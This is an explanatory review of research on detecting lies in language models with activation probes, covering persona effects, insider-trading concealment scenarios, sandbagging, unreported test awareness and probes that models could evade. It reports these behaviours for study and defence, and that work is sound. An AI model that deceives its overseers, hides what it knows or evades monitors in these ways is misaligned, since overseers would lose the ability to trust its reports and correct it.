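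If models track their listeners in the same way, a model may not compute what a listener believes until it has to use that belief. Before then, its activations might hold only the information needed to work it out, such as who saw what, and a probe applied too early would miss the belief.

A probe for beliefs could also react to outdated information in general. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, compared three kinds of outdated information in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. In the third, Python code copies a list and then changes the original. Largely the same middle-layer attention heads registered that the belief, the photograph or the copy no longer matched the current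 state of things, and later heads then retrieved the old value. The heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code.

Sahin and colleagues then took the signal these heads gave for outdated photographs and added it to stories about Alice. It shifted the model's answers about her belief slightly more than the signal from other belief stories did, and the signal from code had about three-quarters of that effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The researchers don't rule out that the model also has machinery specific to beliefs, and they didn't test beliefs about beliefs.

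This shared signal would be a problem for a second-order-belief probe in an agent that works with files. Monday night's backup no longer matches the shared drive, so the probe might react to the outdated backup even if the agent had not misled the manager about it.

These studies also cover only what a character in a story already believes, while a deceiver has to predict what its own listener will believe after hearing a sentence it hasn't yet produced. Representing a false belief isn't a sign of deception either, since a tutor has to represent a pupil's mistake to correct it. Berger's detector would have to determine whether the model predicts that its answer will create the false belief or remove it.

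### Changing what the listener already knows

The most direct test of whether a deceiver takes account of its listener is to change only what the listener knows and see whether the deception changes too. The same test would show whether the model that lies to Alice does so out of habit or as a tactic. A related test changes whether the listener can still act on the message. In Taylor and Bergen's signalling games, 11 of 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often when the other player had yet to choose. This suggests that those models were sensitive to whether a lie could work, but the other player's knowledge stayed the same.

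Shkolnikov varied what the listener knew. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, each played a trading system called Alpha that had bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. A manager called Amy then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether Alpha had received non-public information before the announcement. In one version of the prompt, Amy knew only what Alpha reported. In the other, she had already seen the tip and knew that Alpha had received it. The prompt also stated that the report would not affect the trade's gains or losses. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities the models gave to the concealing and truthful answers.

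Both models leaned further towards concealment when Amy didn't already know, Gemma by 33 percentage points and Qwen by 13. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. The difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "no" was the concealing answer, but only 8 and 1 when "yes" was.

A bias towards answering "yes" could explain this gap. The sentence about what Amy knew also stated that someone had told Alpha about the merger before it was public, which may have made "yes" more likely whatever the question. That would exaggerate the effect when "yes" was truthful and hide it when "yes" was the lie. If the bias was equally strong in both cases, averaging the two effects cancels it and leaves the 33 and 13 points.

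That sentence may also have made an honest answer more likely just by repeating the truth, regardless of who knew it, and averaging wouldn't remove this effect. Researchers could check by having the prompt attribute the same knowledge to someone other than Amy. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up on how the prompt described Amy's belief, but it was inconclusive.

If Amy's knowledge did cause the difference, the models' activations must distinguish an informed Amy from an uninformed one. But the models need not foresee what she will conclude. They could follow the rule "don't deny what the listener already knows", which requires tracking only her present knowledge. Researchers could test for foresight by giving Amy a clue, such as a phone record showing a call to Alpha just before the trade. A model that foresees her conclusions should change its story to account for the call, while one that follows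 the rule should keep denying the tip.

Researchers could also test this by patching only the model's internal information about what Amy has seen and checking whether the model then stops concealing the tip. Prakash and colleagues did this kind of patching for characters who could see each other, but only in stories in which nobody lies. Shkolnikov's test of Amy's knowledge measured only answer probabilities.

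## Whether a role or a prompt changes the belief itself

The models that hid a confidential tip from the fictional Amy were playing a role. Smith and colleagues doubt that an earlier version of this scenario shows real deception, because the model may only be following an instruction to play a deceiver. A role might also change what a model represents as true, in which case a false statement made in the role conceals nothing.

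### Lying, acting or believing it

Suppose a prompt tells a model that it is a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, and the model tells a user that the Earth does not orbit the Sun. It may be lying, which means it represents the Earth as orbiting the Sun and says otherwise to mislead the user. It may be acting, like a novelist writing dialogue for readers who know it is fiction. Or it may be sincere, because in this context it represents the Earth as standing still.

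| If the model is | A truth probe should read its answer as | Sign of deception in the activations | When someone challenges the answer or ends the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | False | Present, if deception leaves one | It may keep up the lie |
| Acting | False | Absent | It drops the claim |
| Sincere | True | Absent | It defends the claim and reasons from it |

A truth probe therefore can't distinguish lying from acting. The difference may depend on something outside the model. For example, if a company prompts the model to play a role and a customer sees only the answer, the answer can still mislead the customer.

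A model that believes the falsehood it states resembles a self-deceiving person, except that its belief need not have been rewarded and may last only until the conversation ends.

### Gemini as a secret agent and as Qwen

MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, includes a scenario in which the model guards a secret facility under the White House and knows of an incident there. The President asks whether the documents are secure. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured him that they were, but wrote its reply as a scene in which it snapped to attention and hid its racing pulse. MASK would count this as a lie, but a model trying to deceive the President would be unlikely to tell him it was nervous.

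Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from actual software developers. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. But asking such questions may create the suspicion they are meant to measure. Gemini's response to a follow-up message is better evidence, and it suggests that Gemini had been playing a role. After being told "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?", it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

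Gemini behaved differently when told in its prompt that it was Alibaba's Qwen. Ordinary questioning rarely got it to give up this identity, though strong evidence against it could. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and neither did giving it a more fantastic character. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, and that Gemini wasn't just obeying its prompt. They suggest that a prompt is more likely to change a model's belief when the model finds the claim plausible.

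This may be right, since a model has little evidence of its own identity beyond its training and its prompt. But the evidence for it is entirely behavioural. Gemini might have been lying about its name, having taken "You are Qwen" as an instruction to use a false name and "pretend" as permission to stop. Finding "Gemini" in its activations while it said "Qwen" would support that explanation.

### Probe readings that change with the conversation

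In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model it was "opposite day". Within a few exchanges, the probe was rating the wrong answers as factual. The probe may have learned to detect which answer the situation called for. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to find a pattern that marked the facts in both situations.

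They summarised its readings with a margin, added up over all the questions:

margin = sum of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

If the probe scores the factual answer to a question at 2 and the other answer at −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 3.

Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The same happened in a conversation where the chatbot ends up describing itself as a god. When a script had two voices argue for and against machine consciousness, the readings swung back and forth.

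A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect. We would expect this if models treat some contexts as fiction and take others at face value. But even the conversations with the strongest effect changed only the readings on their own subject, so the model hadn't replaced its whole picture of the world.

### A scholar in the year 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether such a change in readings explains a model's answers. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. Given a set of falsehoods from that era, the models affirmed 3% to 6% without the persona and 41% to 89% with it. The readings of truth probes shifted in the same direction.

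Ghosh then removed the truth directions that the probes relied on, which reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. Suppose the persona raises the share of falsehoods that a model calls true from 5% to 65%. A 13% reduction in that effect would lower the share only to about 57%. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, even though its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94.

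The shift in readings counts against a fixed inner record of the truth, which would give the same reading for "the Sun circles the Earth" whatever part the model was playing. The effect of deleting the record counts against the idea that a model's answers depend on it. If the persona had changed the answers by changing the record, deleting the record should have undone most of the change. It did not, so the persona evidently changed the answers in some other way.

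However, the second finding weakens the first. Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as belief-like only if the model uses it. If the answers hardly depend on these directions, the directions' movement is poor evidence that the models had come to believe that the Sun circles the Earth. The models may have been playing a role, with the probe tracking what the role called for rather than what the models believed.

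Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less confident about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Boxo and colleagues found dozens of redundant directions that separated honest from deceptive arguments, so a truth representation could remain after a few are removed. Ghosh's figures also cover only the persona's effect on answers, and a model's ordinary honest answers may depend more on the truth directions.

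### Whether the default belief survives

One reply is that a model keeps its ordinary belief alongside the role's, and that many probes miss it because they were detecting something else. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It defines a model's default belief as what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, which the researchers checked by sampling five answers to each question. They count any answer that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if it agrees with the role. This definition is broader than the usual one and would make the sincere astronomer a liar. They chose it for safety reasons, because users receive the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it.

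The researchers gave Llama 3.3 and two Gemma models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict basic facts, including a flat-earther, a *Star Trek* citizen and a Victorian who blames cholera on foul air. They collected 8,916 answers, half from the personas and half from the default assistant. They tested eight earlier probes, one in two versions, and a new probe of their own.

In the easier test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the persona's prompt. In the harder test, both the true and the false answer followed the persona's prompt. In a third test, without personas, the researchers asked for the answer to a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets, then supplied the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama. An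 AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe mostly ranked false answers above true ones.

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probe: simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an order to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
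| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

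Nearly all the earlier probes ranked a wrong answer that followed the instructions above a right answer that didn't. In the harder persona test, the false answer is also the one that follows the instructions, which helps explain why several probes did so badly there. A character's belief seems to matter less than an instruction. When a prompt said that a character named Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but left the model free to disagree, four of the earlier probes still ranked 42 above 13 almost every time. Instruction-following might also explain part of the shift in Ghosh's readings.

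The new probe's training data included questions with an order to answer wrongly, so the probe couldn't succeed by giving high scores to answers that followed instructions. Its average AUROC across the personas was at least 0.9 in each of the three models. The activations therefore still distinguished true answers from false ones when the prompt told the model to play someone who would confuse the two.

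This is good evidence that the default belief survives a short prompt, with some reservations. The true answers in the harder test were ones the model would not have given in that role. They also came from the assistant and may have sounded like it, so the probe could have used their style as well as their truth. The probe did worst on fictional characters, whose worlds have different facts. The scores for both kinds of answer could also have moved towards "true" without changing the AUROC.

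Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on deliberately reversed answers, yet its readings still flipped. Their conversations were longer, and the readings flipped on questions about the conversation's topic, which was often the model itself. In contrast, von Klinski and colleagues used a single question about a settled fact, and they acknowledge that models often drift into other personas over many turns. A default belief may hold up much better in their single-question setting.

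A role may also change how a model encodes a property without erasing it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models internally represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. If this is also true of truth, a probe built on the default assistant could misread a belief that hasn't changed.

### Personas that go deeper than a prompt

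In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared several ways of giving a model a persona. They used 15 historical characters and statements that each character would have accepted but that are false today, such as Darwin's supposed belief that light travels through an ether. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They trained new probes for the models they had fine-tuned, so that they would not mistake a change in encoding for a change in belief.

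Prompts changed the models' answers but had little effect on the readings. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character raised the readings for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The researchers then presented such a belief as the model's own statement and replied that many experts disagree. The model kept to the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the same era. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

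These readings changed much less than the title of Ghosh's post suggests. One reason may be that Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, so the model was reading the claims instead of making them.

Deeper training had larger effects. Training Llama on a written constitution for the character and on introspective descriptions in the character's voice raised its readings by 0.12, and the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Training on harmful medical advice raised readings by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities, and the model defended 56% of the false statements in the test.

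### Beliefs from invented documents

Researchers can also try to change a belief directly by fine-tuning a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as true. Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that beliefs implanted this way can behave much like ordinary knowledge, though those that contradict basic facts remain fragile. When asked, the original Llama model rated many of the documents as highly artificial, yet training on them still changed its beliefs.

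Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared training a model on documents about a false claim with stating the claim in a prompt. They decoded the middle layers of a small Qwen model with a refined logit lens and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". With the claim only in the prompt, these words appeared often, and when the model went along with the claim, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. After training, the words largely disappeared for that claim but not for others. This supports the view that a prompt alone usually leaves the default belief in place, while training can replace it.

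For part of this comparison, the original model read answers written by another model, because it wouldn't have given them itself. That could have produced some of the "false" readings, but the researchers found a similar pattern when the model read only the prompt.

They then trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim in a marked field of the prompt. Afterwards they put new false claims in that field. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% in the model trained on ten thousand claims. Words for falsehood hardly appeared in the activations, though their absence does not prove belief, and the model gave up the claims more easily under pushback than models trained on documents about the specific claim. Still, stating a claim in the prompt apparently now had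 much of the effect that normally requires training on that claim, and a probe looking for a concealed truth in such a model might find none.

Like Cooney and colleagues with their trained liars, Sutradhar and Roger checked whether the model acted on its supposed beliefs in new tasks. It did in some coding and estimation tasks, though it cited the prompt more often than a model trained on the specific claim did.

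The default belief may belong to a role. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained Qwen3 on documents stating that "Qwen3" believes some claim *even though it is false*. The model partly adopted the claim when it was harmless, and much less when it could hurt the user. Putting the same statement in a prompt had no effect. If documents about what Qwen3 believes can change what Qwen3 says, then the helpful assistant is to some extent a character the model has learned to play. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that no prompt can reveal what a model really thinks independently of context, and this applies to the neutral prompt that von Klinski and colleagues used to establish default belief. The answers to that prompt show what the assistant would say, which is enough to detect a departure from it, but they don't show that the model has a single belief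 underlying all its roles.

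## Whether a stored truth can be read from outside

The argument's last premise is that researchers can in principle read whatever a system encodes. For lie detection, this requires that the truth is in the activations while the model lies, that it takes a similar form from one lie to the next, and that an outsider can find it without already knowing which statements are lies. Von Klinski and colleagues knew which answers were true when they tested their probe on sums and basic facts, but someone monitoring a capable model often won't know this.

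The model could represent the truth even if the other two claims fail. Suppose the company checks its drive, works out which of the agent's past denials were lies, and trains a probe to separate them from the honest ones. The probe might detect lies about deleted files but miss a lie about an email, because the model represents that lie differently. If the company couldn't check the drive, it would have no labelled examples for training the probe.

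Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a gap of this kind in Google's Gemma 2. They used ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. When they trained a probe on labelled examples from one set and tested it on the rest of that set, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe trained on generic honest and deceptive prompts averaged only 0.689. The activations therefore contained usable information about which answers were deceptive, but the generic probe mostly missed it. (Some of the near-perfect scores may come from incidental differences within a set, such as topic.)

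### Chess moves with no common cause

The chess program that often plays discovered attacks has no internal variable for them. It plays whichever move leads to the best-scoring position, and discovered attacks tend to score well because the opponent may be able to answer only one of the two threats. In one game a bishop moves and unmasks a rook, and in another a knight unmasks a queen. Someone who compared the program's calculations in the two games would find moves and scores, but no number that distinguishes discovered attacks from other strong moves. Smith and colleagues call this tacit representation, a regularity in behaviour that doesn't easily reduce to a common mechanical cause.

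A language model might lie in a similar way. It could compare possible replies to the manager by what each would lead to, then choose the best, which would sometimes be a lie. The model would not have to represent the reply as deceptive. But it would still have to use the hidden fact whenever its best reply depended on it, as when the agent opposes restoring the backup. Tacit deception is therefore a bigger problem for a probe designed to detect lying than for one designed to detect the hidden fact.

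Today's language models probably don't search like this, but Smith and colleagues think a model that reasoned at length in its activations instead of in writing might come closer.

### Different lies, different directions

A model's activations for one token at one layer are thousands of numbers, which together give the coordinates of a point. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it measures how far the point lies along one direction. Suppose there are only two numbers, with honest answers at (0, 0), outright lies at (3, 0) and evasions at (0, 3). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives outright lies a score of 3 but gives evasions 0, the same as honest answers. A probe with weights (1, 1) gives both a score of 3. A single probe can therefore work even if different kinds of deception have different directions, but whoever trains it needs examples of each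 kind.

Boxo and colleagues, who found between 20 and nearly 100 directions in several models, counted them by deleting them one at a time. They trained a probe, removed its direction *w* from every list of activations *h*, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. With *w* scaled to length 1, each deletion is:

new *h* = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

All these directions came from one task, in which models argued for wrong answers. They show that one kind of deception can leave many traces, but they don't show that different kinds of deception leave different traces.

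To compare kinds of deception directly, Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of honest and deceptive prompts for 16 of them, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each pair. On each of ten sets of test answers, they compared the generic probe with the specialised probe that did best on that set. The table gives AUROCs for five of the sets.

| Test answers | Generic probe | Best specialised probe |
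|---|---|---|
| Lies the model was told to tell in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Doing badly on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Choosing the best probe after seeing the results overstates how well the specialised probes perform. But when the researchers chose the best probe using half of a set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the advantage isn't just luck. The best single probe they could pick in advance averaged 0.721 across all ten sets.

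The kinds of deception also overlap. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The researchers also told the model to deceive in one way at a time and tested all 16 probes on its answers. The probe for the matching kind ranked in the top three in only half the cases, and for some kinds, such as hoaxes, many of the probes could detect the deception. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes partly detect a shared signal, which they interpret as an intent to deceive.

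That interpretation is doubtful. It rests on an analysis of 2,000 probes, in which the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. But each training statement followed both an honest prompt and a deceptive one, so a probe could learn only from the prompt. The probes may have learned the effects of an order to deceive rather than an intent to deceive.

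In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully when asked whether the company had known of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role. Von Klinski and colleagues similarly found that many probes track whether an answer follows instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend building a separate probe for each threat that worries a developer. Hollinsworth and colleagues responded to the same evidence with a single, more complex probe, and its better results on trained liars suggest that one detector can cover at least some of the variety in these threats. Detecting a lie is still different from finding what produces it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception and at controlling it do not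 always go together.

### Looking for truth without an answer key

Unlike these probes, which all learned from labelled examples, the consistency method of Burns and colleagues needs no labels. It penalises a probe unless the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 and the smaller one is close to 0. These conditions don't determine which statement gets the higher probability. For a thousand pairs, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to pick one statement from each, and all meet both conditions perfectly. One way picks every truth and another picks every falsehood, so researchers need to know at least a few answers to tell which of the two they have found.

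In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that features other than truth can satisfy both conditions equally well. Suppose each pair consists of a "yes" answer and a "no" answer to a question. A probe that selects "yes" when the question mentions an animal and "no" otherwise would meet the conditions perfectly without detecting truth.

The proof doesn't show that the method will find such a feature in practice. A simple probe can use only features that the activations encode in a simple form, and there may be few of these. The method relies on truth being the most prominent one.

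Levinstein and Herrmann found that the truth didn't stand out in a 30-billion-parameter Llama model. They paired simple sentences about science and companies with their negations. At one layer, the probe met the two conditions almost perfectly, with an average penalty of 0.003, but was right only 57% of the time. It gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.99 and sentences with "not" 0.01, so it had learned to detect negation. They had adjusted the activations to hide this difference, as Burns and colleagues had done, but the adjustment didn't work. At another layer, the probe had found some other feature and was right 50% of the time.

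Burns and colleagues' original results also varied between models. Accuracy was 84.8% on the best model but 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model they tested that has the same design as today's chatbots.

A better adjustment might hide the word "not", as Levinstein and Herrmann accept, but it wouldn't answer their more general objection. For any statement *x*, the laws of probability guarantee that:

Pr(*x* is true and commonly believed) + Pr(*x* is false or not commonly believed) = 1

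A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" is therefore as consistent as one that detects "true". Requiring probes to obey more laws of probability would exclude some alternatives to truth, but not this one. The difference between the two probes matters most when a model stores a truth that people don't know, because common belief then doesn't indicate what is true.

Labelled examples are of limited help because researchers can label only statements they already know to be true or false. A probe trained on these may learn a feature that merely coincides with truth in the examples. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this risk to training a classifier on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise the ground, and then call a cow on sand a camel. Similarly, a probe that detects "true and easy to verify" could pass every test its developers are able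 to mark, yet fail on a claim they can't check.

They tried to fix the negation problem by training new probes on all their ordinary sentences, including those about science, and on 550 labelled negations about companies. The probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated science sentences correctly. That was an older model, and researchers have since built probes from much more varied data. Still, a probe that works on every kind of statement in its training data may fail on a new kind.

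### Detectors that recognised the speaker

A detector can also succeed by recognizing which model wrote a text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors for models that do badly on purpose. These detectors classify embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. They caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the test mixed texts from different models, but 2% when it compared only texts from the same model. The detectors had learned to tell the models apart, and could do so even when both models were honest.

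The detectors read finished text, not the activations of the model that wrote it, so this result doesn't show that activation probes have the same fault. But a probe could easily develop it if the lies in its training data came from one model and the honest answers from another. A test that compares two models could have the same problem. The Bird Labs test by Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore deserves more weight, because in it one model made the same denial truthfully to one customer and falsely to another.

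Lin and colleagues found a related problem with using a trusted model to read answers and rate how suspicious they are. The ratings partly reflected whether an answer was wrong (a correlation of −0.66), and a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. Checking whether a model's answers stayed consistent across contexts worked better, catching 67% of the deceptive cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. So there is a signal of deception, but a detector can score well without picking it up.

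### Sentences about the probe itself

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no truth probe can be perfect, whatever its design or training. Jansma adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't fully define truth for its own sentences. English can describe a probe, so one can give the probe this sentence: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true if the probe scores it as false and false if the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way.

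Jansma tried this on a small probe for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on 120 sentences, the probe classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly. It also worked on "This sentence is written in English", which refers to itself without paradox. On sentences like the one about its own score, the probe's readings varied with no clear pattern.

Allowing degrees of truth removes only some of the paradoxes. If "This sentence is not true" has a score of *x*, it should also have a score of 1 − *x*, so a score of 0.5 is consistent. But no score works for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". Any score below 0.5 would make the sentence true, and any other score would make it false.

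The argument is sound, but it rules out only a probe that is right about every sentence, including sentences about the probe itself. A probe doesn't have to meet that standard to help find out whether an agent deleted a file. Jansma grants that truth probes work surprisingly well in simple cases.

A lie detector is meant to read what the model believes, which can differ from what is true. Suppose a belief probe shows that the model rejects the sentence "This probe will show that the model rejects this sentence." The sentence is then true, so the model is mistaken. The probe has still read the model's belief correctly, so there is no contradiction.

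### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only what its builders chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed by Anthropic researchers that doesn't need a preset question or labelled examples. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. If the model has inferred that the user is a woman, for example, mentioning this in the description should help the second copy rebuild the activations. The tool does pick up users' gender and occupation.

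Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to check the model for problems. They found cases where Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they supported these findings with other methods. This comes close to reading a concealed belief from outside, although not mentioning a suspicion is different from lying about it.

The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, or even for making sense to people, so a phrase could help the second copy rebuild the activations while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, but a striking description still needs independent support. A detector that works today may also stop working if a model is trained against it, because that training can make the model either more honest or better at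 evading the detector.

Reading activations matters more as models write down less of their reasoning. In 2025, Smith and colleagues said that models reliably wrote out their plans when they deceived strategically, so a monitor could catch them by reading the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text now support Anthropic's monitors of deployed models, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
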